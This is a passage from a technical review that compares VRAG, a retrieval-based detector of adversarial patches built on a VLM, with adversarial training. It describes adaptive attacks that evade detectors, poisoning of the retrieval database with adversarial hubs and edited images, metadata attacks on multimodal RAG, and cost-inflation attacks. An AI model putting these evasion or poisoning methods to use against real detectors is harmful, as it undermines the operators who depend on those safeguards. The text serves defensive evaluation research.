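*PhysPatch* shows that small patches can influence these VLMs, but it does not test an attack on a patch detector. A VLM that detects an imaginary stop sign might still output "yes" when asked whether someone has tampered with the image. To attack VRAG, the attacker would have to optimise the patch for the answer "no", with examples of attacks in the prompt, while also fooling the protected classifier. The results do not show that a small patch can meet all these conditions at once.

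### Why missing gradients offer little protection

An attacker can optimise a patch directly against VRAG's CLIP similarity scores, which have gradients, and ignore the threshold until the final check. The threshold and the yes-or-no answer give no useful gradient, just like the neighbours' votes in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. But if an altered patch lowers a cell's similarity from 0.83 to 0.82, the attacker knows that the change helped, even though the cell stays above the threshold. Sitawarin and Wagner's smoothed-vote attack used the same idea.

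The VLM's answer also comes from a continuous score. With an open model such as UI-TARS, the attacker can compute how each pixel affects the probability of "yes", although this takes a lot of memory for a model with 72 billion parameters. The attacker can't access Gemini's internals, but can optimise the patch against other models and hope that it transfers, as Guo and colleagues did. Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, describe a similar attack on video question-answering systems. The attack used a substitute model to find and alter the key frames.

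A failed optimisation can also make a detector look more secure than it is. One detector that Carlini and Wagner studied runs an input through many randomly altered copies of the classifier and flags it if their outputs differ. Their first adaptive attack combined the classifier's output and the detector's disagreement score in one objective, and the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. The objective worked poorly because the disagreement score varied so widely that no single weight balanced it against the other terms.

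They then replaced the objective with a simpler one, which required many random copies to all receive the attacker's chosen label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked much stronger than it was. Anyone attacking VRAG could likewise stop too early, after a failure caused by poorly chosen weights λ and μ, so they should check whether each penalty fell during the optimisation.

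### The ten detectors that failed in 2017

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods from seven recent papers. Some trained a second network to recognise attacks, some looked for unusual statistical patterns, and others blurred the input or randomised the classifier. Many seemed very accurate against older, weaker attacks. Carlini and Wagner first tried a stronger attack designed without regard to the detector, then attacks tailored to each detector.

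The table shows four of the detectors. The last column gives the average ℓ2 size of the change needed to fool the classifier alone, then the size needed to fool both the classifier and the detector.

| Detector | Detection of weaker attacks | Detection of the stronger attack | Change needed without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "attacked" class, MNIST | nearly 100% | 98.5% | 2.05 and 2.26 |
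| Separate detection network, MNIST | nearly 100% | 98% | 2.05 and 2.31 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 and 0.227 |
| Disagreement between random copies, MNIST | 96%, with under 1% false alarms | 75% | 2.05 and 3.68 |

Six of the ten methods were much less effective than expected even against attacks not designed to evade them. Against attacks that were, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple images. Randomising the classifier worked best. On CIFAR-10, it forced attackers to change images about five times as much, but people still could not see the change.

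The detector most similar to VRAG's search estimated how densely clean training images surrounded an input in the classifier's embedding space. Carlini and Wagner describe it as essentially a nearest-neighbour method. It failed on CIFAR-10 even without a tailored attack, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density score than the originals. On MNIST, it increased the average change an attack had to make to an image from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice something wrong.

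In an experiment by Carlini and Wagner, the defender had 95% of the training images and the attacker had the other 5%. The attacker used that 5% to build a substitute detector, and the resulting attack also worked on the real detector without larger changes to the images. Keeping VRAG's database secret might therefore offer limited protection if an attacker can generate similar patches with the published methods.

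The ten detectors protected small classifiers against changes spread over the whole image, and none used a VLM or a database of attacks, so the study does not show that VRAG would fail too. It is still a reason for caution about VRAG's results so far, which all come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

### Poisoning the database

Attackers who can add entries to the database as it grows can try to influence which examples the detector retrieves. They could add entries if the defender accepts patches from outsiders or automatically stores suspicious images that users submit. The automatic updates that Kazoom and colleagues plan would make checks on new entries more important.

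An attacker could try to cause false alarms by crafting an entry that resembles many clean images, so that the search keeps returning it. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) calls such an entry an adversarial hub. In a test that searched for images matching captions, a single hub created using 100 random queries was the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 queries. The most common natural hub was the top result for 102.

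VRAG's threshold makes this harder, because an entry must have a similarity of at least 0.77 and not merely rank first. Suppose an attacker placed an entry exactly at the average CLIP embedding m. Using Levi and Gilboa's measurements, its similarity to a typical photograph would be about

$$\frac{\|m\|}{\sqrt{\|m\|^2+\|\sigma\|^2}} = \frac{0.94}{\sqrt{0.94^2+1}} \approx 0.68$$

This is well above the 0.47 expected for two unrelated photographs but below the threshold, so one entry would probably not match every clean image. Several entries aimed at common subjects, such as patterned clothes or shop signs, might still match many. The hubness study also found that existing methods for reducing natural hubs did not stop hubs aimed at particular subjects.

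An attacker may also poison the database to help an attack go undetected. Poisoned entries could displace the useful examples in the prompt, but they cannot push an attacked image below τ, because new entries never lower a cell's score.

*Vis-Poison* (2026) describes an attack on multimodal RAG that needs only one poisoned image per question and no control over text. The attacker takes a clean, relevant image and edits a small part of it. The image stays similar enough for the retriever to select it, but the edited part leads the model towards a wrong answer. An attacker might adapt this to VRAG by adding an image that the search would retrieve for a planned attack but that would not help the VLM recognise the patch.

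These attacks usually require the attacker to know the future question. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) considers the harder case in which the attacker does not. Someone trying to cause false alarms in VRAG would face this difficulty because they cannot predict every clean image, but someone hiding their own attack would not, since they choose the attacked image.

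An attacker can also target the text attached to an entry. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) reports an attack that alters only the images' metadata. It succeeded up to 91% of the time in tests with four retrievers and two generators. VRAG's prompt contains little text about each example, which limits this kind of attack. The risk would grow if the defender added descriptions, or clean examples with labels, because an attacker could then label a known patch as harmless.

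None of these experiments poisoned an attack detector, so their success rates do not apply directly to VRAG. A defender can still take simple precautions, such as recording each entry's source and reviewing new entries before adding them.

### Delay and cost

A detector can also fail by producing its result too late. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 31 metres in the 2.25 seconds that VRAG needs with Gemini 2.0. Checking every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video would take about 68 parallel processes, and each result would still arrive more than two seconds late. The delay would matter much less when reviewing recordings after an incident.

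The cost may be too high even when a short delay is acceptable. A service that receives a million images a day would need about 26 processes running continuously, and each call would send the VLM up to five pictures. An attacker could submit many images to increase the bill or delay other users. Calling the VLM only when the search finds a match would reduce the normal workload, but an attacker could still trigger the call by putting a well-known patch in every image.

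## How does retrieval-based detection compare with adversarial training?

Adversarial training changes the classifier so that it labels attacked inputs correctly without a separate detector. Tramèr describes it as the only defence without a mathematical guarantee that has remained effective over time. No published experiment seems to directly compare adversarial training with a retrieval-based detector, so any comparison has to draw on results from separate experiments.

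### One pass of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make it small on the worst altered version of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x,\epsilon)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\right]$$

B(x, ε) is the set of images the attacker can make from x within the budget. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier against it.

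A classifier with two inputs illustrates both parts. Let x = (0.5, 0.2) and let the weights be w = (1, −2). The score is 1·0.5 − 2·0.2 = 0.1, and the classifier is correct when the score is positive. The loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), or about 0.64. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.1.

1. *Inner attack.* The first weight is positive and the second negative, so the attacker lowers the first input and raises the second. This gives x′ = (0.4, 0.3) with a score of −0.2. The label is now wrong, and the loss has risen to 0.80.
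2. *Outer update.* The training program computes how the loss on x′ depends on the weights and takes a step that lowers it. With a step size of 1, the weights become (1.22, −1.84), and the score of x′ rises to −0.06.

The classifier still mislabels x′, but a second pass brings the score to 0.07. It then classifies this image correctly under every change within the budget. Training a real network means repeating this for millions of images, and the attack must be rerun from scratch each time because the weights have changed.

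### What robustness costs

The inner attack makes training slow. A common version takes ten gradient steps, each of which runs the network forwards and backwards once. Updating the weights takes one more run, so each batch needs about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used four robust ImageNet classifiers, three of which had trained for 300 epochs, or passes through the training set. With 1.3 million training images, each of those three needed about 390 million attacks.

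Adversarial training with a one-step attack takes much less compute than training with a multi-step attack, but it can fail suddenly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100 at four noise levels. At the three lower levels, the robust accuracy of the one-step method N-FGSM was only about one percentage point below that of ten-step training. At the highest level, N-FGSM's robust accuracy was 0.00%, while ten-step training had 4.13%. A modified one-step method had 3.46% at that level, so the failure is avoidable.

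Fine-tuning a pretrained model is another way to save time. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) reports that a few epochs are enough to make CLIP's image encoder more robust. It compares several methods with different inner attacks. TeCoA's attack moves the image's embedding away from the text of its class label, and FARE's moves it away from the embedding of the original image. The paper's own method also uses a detailed caption, so that training covers more than the main object.

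Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for all 186 adversarially trained models listed up to 2024 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. The last column compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or similar design.

| Data and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean change in clean accuracy |
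|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

These are averages over several years of work, and the best models do better. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget, by Amini and colleagues, correctly labels 93.6% of clean images but only 75.28% after AutoAttack changes them by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255.

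The estimates of lost accuracy are least certain for CIFAR, where Bunzel often had to use a related design as the baseline. For ImageNet, he had an exact match for every model, but he took the ordinary models' accuracies from their original training recipes rather than later, improved ones, so the true loss may be larger.

A model can also lose robustness on images unlike those it trained on. Waseda and colleagues trained CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 16 other datasets, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. With the TeCoA method, the model scored 63.3% on clean ImageNet images and 32.8% on attacked ones. On the other datasets it averaged 43.3% and 21.8%, so it kept about half of its clean accuracy in both cases. A related method, TGA-ZSR, lost more accuracy under attack, falling from 83.4% to 31.1% on ImageNet and from 51.1% to 10.3% on the other datasets.

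None of these scores applies to patches. A patch can change a pixel by up to 255 levels, about 64 times the ImageNet budget, so a model that ranks high on RobustBench can still fail against a patch.

### Training against a patch

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, give a rare result for training against patches. They attacked models that interpret infrared pictures. The patch is a grid of curved lines, which the person being filmed can wear as cold strips under a jacket. The attack optimises one patch for all pictures, using a search that needs embeddings from the model's encoder but no gradients.

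The main target was OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, adapted to infrared pictures. An attack succeeded if the model labeled a picture of a person as anything else.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 94.33% |
| Image repair, patch location unknown | 45.33% |
| Image repair, patch location given | 24.67% |
| Adversarial training, original patch | 15.33% |
| Adversarial training, patch re-optimised against the trained model | 78.00% |

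Adversarial training lost most of its benefit when Hu and colleagues re-optimised the patch against it, although it had looked like the best defence before then. Attack success after re-optimisation was only about 16 points below the undefended rate.

This is strong evidence against training on a known patch, but weaker evidence against adversarial training in general. The training set contained randomly bent, moved and rescaled versions of a patch that Hu and colleagues had already optimised. They do not describe computing new patches against the model as it changed, which the inner maximisation in min-max training requires. Full min-max training would take longer and might be more robust.

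Even the 15.33% may overstate how well adversarial training works. The training pictures all had labels containing "person", and the test pictures all showed people, so a model that had only learned to answer "person" more often would also resist the attack. Accuracy on other objects would reveal such a bias, but the published defence results do not include it.

A database of known patches could fail against a re-optimised patch in the same way, but nobody has published this test for VRAG.

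### What the case for VRAG leaves out

Kazoom and colleagues argue that adversarial training is resource-intensive, overfits to the attacks used in training and generalises poorly to new ones. But their tables include no results for an adversarially trained model, so they cannot show whether VRAG is better than adversarial training at any task.

The criticisms are reasonable, but some apply to VRAG too. Its database also consists of known attacks, and its performance on unfamiliar ones is largely untested. Kazoom and colleagues also object that defences based on retraining need large amounts of labelled adversarial data. But labelling takes little work in adversarial training, because an attacked picture of a dog keeps the label "dog". Most of the added computation goes into generating the attacks.

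The closest study to a direct comparison tests a training-free defence that doesn't use retrieval. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) protects VLMs that answer questions about images. A language model rewrites the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. The VLM answers all fifteen, and the defence combines the answers, mainly by majority vote, to correct the VLM's output, but it doesn't flag adversarial inputs.

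Xu and colleagues compared PDA with versions of the VLM LLaVA-1.5 whose image encoders were adversarially fine-tuned with TeCoA or FARE. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 2/255. Each cell gives the score on clean images, then on attacked ones. Caption scores measure similarity, multiplied by 100.

| Task and model size | No defence | TeCoA | FARE | PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 7 billion parameters | 86.2 / 44.5 | 78.7 / 68.9 | 82.8 / 70.3 | 87.1 / 75.4 |
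| Questions, 13 billion | 88.6 / 59.3 | 83.0 / 67.2 | 83.8 / 72.9 | 87.9 / 78.7 |
| Naming objects, 7 billion | 62.5 / 24.8 | 61.3 / 56.9 | 64.0 / 51.1 | 75.8 / 57.0 |
| Naming objects, 13 billion | 64.6 / 32.0 | 69.7 / 61.1 | 69.5 / 62.5 | 79.8 / 56.6 |
| Captions, 7 billion | 85.8 / 75.3 | 81.1 / 78.3 | 83.5 / 80.6 | 86.0 / 77.4 |
| Captions, 13 billion | 86.5 / 75.7 | 82.3 / 79.1 | 83.3 / 80.5 | 86.2 / 77.8 |

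PDA always did best of the three defences on clean pictures. Under attack, it was clearly the best at answering questions but not at writing captions, and at naming objects it either tied for best or did worse. Unlike fine-tuned weights, it also slowed the model down. In one set-up, the time per picture rose from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds, though a lighter version took 5.5.

The attacks may have been too weak for a conclusive comparison. As the attack budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255, PDA's accuracy on questions fell only from 75% to 72%, and the undefended model still scored 39%. In Fu and Zhang's survey, CLIP lost nearly all its accuracy on food photographs at 1/255, so a strong attack on a model built around CLIP should do more damage than these attacks did. Some of the questions may also be easy to guess, which would raise the score.

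Xu and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks that averaged over many rewritten questions, and the lowest score on questions was 70%. Surprisingly, the attack that averaged over both the rewriting and the splitting did less harm than attacks that averaged over only one. This may mean the optimisation worked poorly, in which case a better attack might still succeed.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

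A detector can reject an input instead of classifying it, but when attacks can change the input only within a fixed distance, this option at most doubles the size of attack a defense can withstand. Tramèr proved this by converting a detector that is robust at distance ε into a slow classifier that is robust at ε/2.

When the detector rejects an attacked image x̂, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image x′ that the detector accepts, and uses the label of x′. If x is the clean image and d measures the distance between images, x′ cannot be far from x:

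$$d(x, x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

The detector is robust within ε of x, so any label it gives x′ must be correct. If ε is 8/255, for example, the attacker can change each pixel by up to 4 levels and the search can change it by up to 4 more, which stays within the 8 that the detector can withstand. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

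The proof also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects any image with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. This detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust. Its clean accuracy is therefore only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy, whereas the first construction loses no clean accuracy.

The search is far too slow to run, but Tramèr argues that computation does not appear to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but doing as well on new images is difficult. The construction needs no extra data, so it would be surprising if a slow search alone made classifiers much more robust.

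This is why he doubts 12 of the 14 detectors, because their results implied classifiers more robust than any known. For example, the results for Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 1.45, compared with 30% for the best classifier. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, which probably explains the high figures. Raghuram and colleagues tested theirs against an adaptive attack, but the results still implied robust accuracy of at least 56%, compared with 10% for the best classifier.

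Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theory much better. One certified classifier withstands changes of 4/255 on 39% of CIFAR-10 images, and a certified detector withstands changes of 8/255 on 37%. Known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. On some tasks, a classifier provably has to give up clean accuracy to become robust, and a detector faces a similar trade-off on those tasks.

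### The same argument for patches

Tramèr left adversarial patches as an open problem because the usual measure of a patch's size, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not satisfy the inequality that the proof relies on.

The proof can be adapted to count patches, though Tramèr's paper does not include this version. If an attacker can overwrite only regions of a fixed shape and size, d(u, v) can be defined as the smallest number of such regions needed to cover every pixel where the images u and v differ. The regions that cover the differences between u and v, combined with those that cover the differences between v and w, cover all the differences between u and w, so d satisfies the triangle inequality. Setting ε = 2 gives ε/2 = 1, so a detector that withstands two patches yields a classifier that withstands one.

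Suppose an attacker puts a patch in the top left corner of a photograph, and the detector rejects the image. The classifier then tries every image that differs from the attacked one within a single region. One of these is the clean photograph. But the search may first reach an image that keeps the attacker's patch and has a second one in the bottom right corner. If the detector accepts that image, the classifier uses its label. A detector robust only to single patches may wrongly accept it, so the argument requires a detector robust to two patches.

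Searching over patches is even less practical than the original search. A 50-by-50-pixel patch has 30,625 possible positions in a 224-by-224-pixel image, and about 10^18,000 possible fillings at each position.

Conversely, a classifier that withstands one patch can be turned into a detector of attacks that use two. The detector rejects any image whose label could change if one more region changed. If an attacked image contains two patches, restoring the original pixels under one of them leaves a single patch, and the classifier labels that image correctly. If the classifier mislabels the attacked image, the two labels differ, so the detector rejects it.

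Tramèr's plausibility check therefore does not apply to VRAG's published results, which concern single patches. Even perfect detection of single patches would not imply a classifier that withstands any, because the implied classifier withstands only half as many patches as the detector catches, and half of one rounds down to zero. Detecting one patch may be easier than labelling the image underneath. Results from certified patch defences also suggest this, since Xiang and colleagues could guarantee an alarm for more ImageNet images than PatchCleanser could guarantee to label correctly.

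However, researchers could compare a claim to detect any two patches with the best known classifiers for one patch, and be suspicious if the claim implied a far better one-patch classifier.

### Scoring a system that may refuse to answer

Detection accuracy and robust accuracy are not comparable, because a detector's score ignores the label. Tramèr recommends scoring the detector and classifier as one system. It succeeds on an image if it labels the clean version correctly and also rejects or correctly labels every attacked version. When a paper gives only separate error rates, they set a lower limit:

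$$\text{robust accuracy with detection} \ge 1 - (\text{false-alarm rate} + \text{missed-attack rate} + \text{clean error})$$

Suppose VRAG has a false-alarm rate of 2% and misses 2% of attacks, and it protects the ordinary ResNet-50 that labelled 76.1% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. Subtracting the classifier's 23.9% clean error and the detector's two 2% error rates from 100% gives a system accuracy of at least 72.1%. The accuracy cannot exceed 76.1%, because the classifier gets the other images wrong even without an attack. A detector with 98% accuracy therefore gives a system accuracy of 72% to 76%. This range assumes that no other patch would defeat the system more often than those tested.

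This score still treats a rejection as equal to a correct label on attacked images. Whether that is fair depends on how the classifier is used. A rejection causes only a short delay if a person can look at the image, but it may be as bad as a mistake if a car has to decide whether to brake. An evaluation should therefore report correct labels, wrong labels and rejections separately so that users can weigh them.

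For example, suppose a robust classifier labels 47 of 100 attacked images correctly and 53 wrongly. A detector in front of an ordinary classifier rejects 90 of the same images, and the classifier labels 1 of the remaining 10 correctly and 9 wrongly. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and *a* for a rejection, the total penalty is 53 for the robust classifier and 9 + 90*a* for the detector system. The detector is the better choice if *a* is below 44/90, or about 0.49, so a rejection must be less than about half as bad as a wrong label.

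Accuracy on clean images matters more when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 images are attacked, a robust classifier that loses 8.5 points of clean accuracy, the ImageNet average in Bunzel's comparison, would mislabel about 8,500 more clean images than an ordinary classifier. At 46.7% robust accuracy, it would label about 47 of the attacked images correctly. If the ordinary classifier got all 100 wrong, each successful attack would have to do as much harm as about 180 ordinary mistakes to justify the switch. A detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would instead reject 1,998 clean images, which users could tolerate more easily if someone reviews the rejected images.

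### The two defences side by side

| | VRAG | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Output under attack | A flag, if the detector notices the patch, and no label | A label, which may be wrong, and no warning |
| Cost before use | About 25 minutes to build the database with one process, plus tuning | An attack on every training batch, for a few epochs of fine-tuning or up to hundreds of epochs |
| Cost during use | About two seconds per image and a large VLM | None beyond running the classifier |
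| Effect on clean inputs | Some false alarms | Lower accuracy, by 8.5 points on average for ImageNet |
| Response to a new attack | Add examples to the database | Train again |
| Access to the classifier | None | The weights, and permission to change them |
| Tests against adaptive attacks | None published | Routine for norm-bounded perturbations, few for patches |

Adversarial training requires access to the classifier, and this alone can decide which method to use. A company that rents a classifier through an online service cannot retrain it, but it can check images before sending them. A company that runs its own classifier on a small device may have no room for a VLM, but it can use adversarial training, which does not make the classifier larger.

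A retrieval database can be updated for a new attack faster than a classifier can be retrained, since even a short fine-tuning run requires generating new adversarial versions of the training images. But the faster update is useful only if the new examples improve detection, and an attacker can re-optimise a patch against either defence.

### Using both

A defender can combine the two methods, most simply by putting a detector in front of an adversarially trained classifier. The detector catches familiar patches, and the classifier resists small perturbations, which VRAG does not target. The system would also have the drawbacks of both methods, including the loss of clean accuracy.

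A defender can avoid most of that loss by sending only the flagged images to the robust classifier. Take a robust classifier with 73.1% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy, and an ordinary one with 81.6% clean accuracy. A detector flags 2% of clean images and 98% of attacked ones. If its errors are unrelated to those of the classifiers, the clean accuracy of the whole system is

$$0.98 \times 81.6\% + 0.02 \times 73.1\% \approx 81.4\%$$

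and it labels at least 0.98 × 46.7% ≈ 45.8% of attacked images correctly. This is close to the better classifier in both cases, and users get a label instead of a refusal. The weak point is the detector. An attacker who can evade it faces only the ordinary classifier, so the arrangement is no stronger against an adaptive attack than the detector is.

There is some evidence that combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one helps preserve clean accuracy. In Bunzel's comparison, MixedNUTS, which combines the two, lost the least clean accuracy of the CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget. Its clean accuracy was within 4.3 points of the best ordinary model's.

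Adversarial training could also protect the detector. VRAG's search depends on CLIP's embeddings, which an attacker can shift with small changes to an image. FARE trains an encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding as the original CLIP gives the clean one. A defender could use such an encoder for the search, but would have to rebuild the database and reset the threshold. The search should still detect a whole patch, which is a much larger change than those in FARE's training. The same encoder would be a poor choice for A4D, the detector that compares images with fixed phrases, because A4D relies on small perturbations shifting the embedding.

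Hu and colleagues suggest combining training with image repair, and their results indicate that retrieval might help by locating the patch. After repair, attacks still succeeded 45% of the time when the patch's location was unknown and 25% when it was known. VRAG's search already identifies the cells that resemble stored patches, so a repair method could use their positions to repair the image before it is classified. Because each cell covers 4% of the image, the repair would also remove harmless detail.

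Xu and colleagues tested one such combination, though only of training-free methods. Accuracy on attacked pictures of objects was 55% with random changes to the image, 57% with PDA, and 67% with both. The attack was not adapted to the pair. No one has yet published results for a retrieval-based detector combined with adversarial training.
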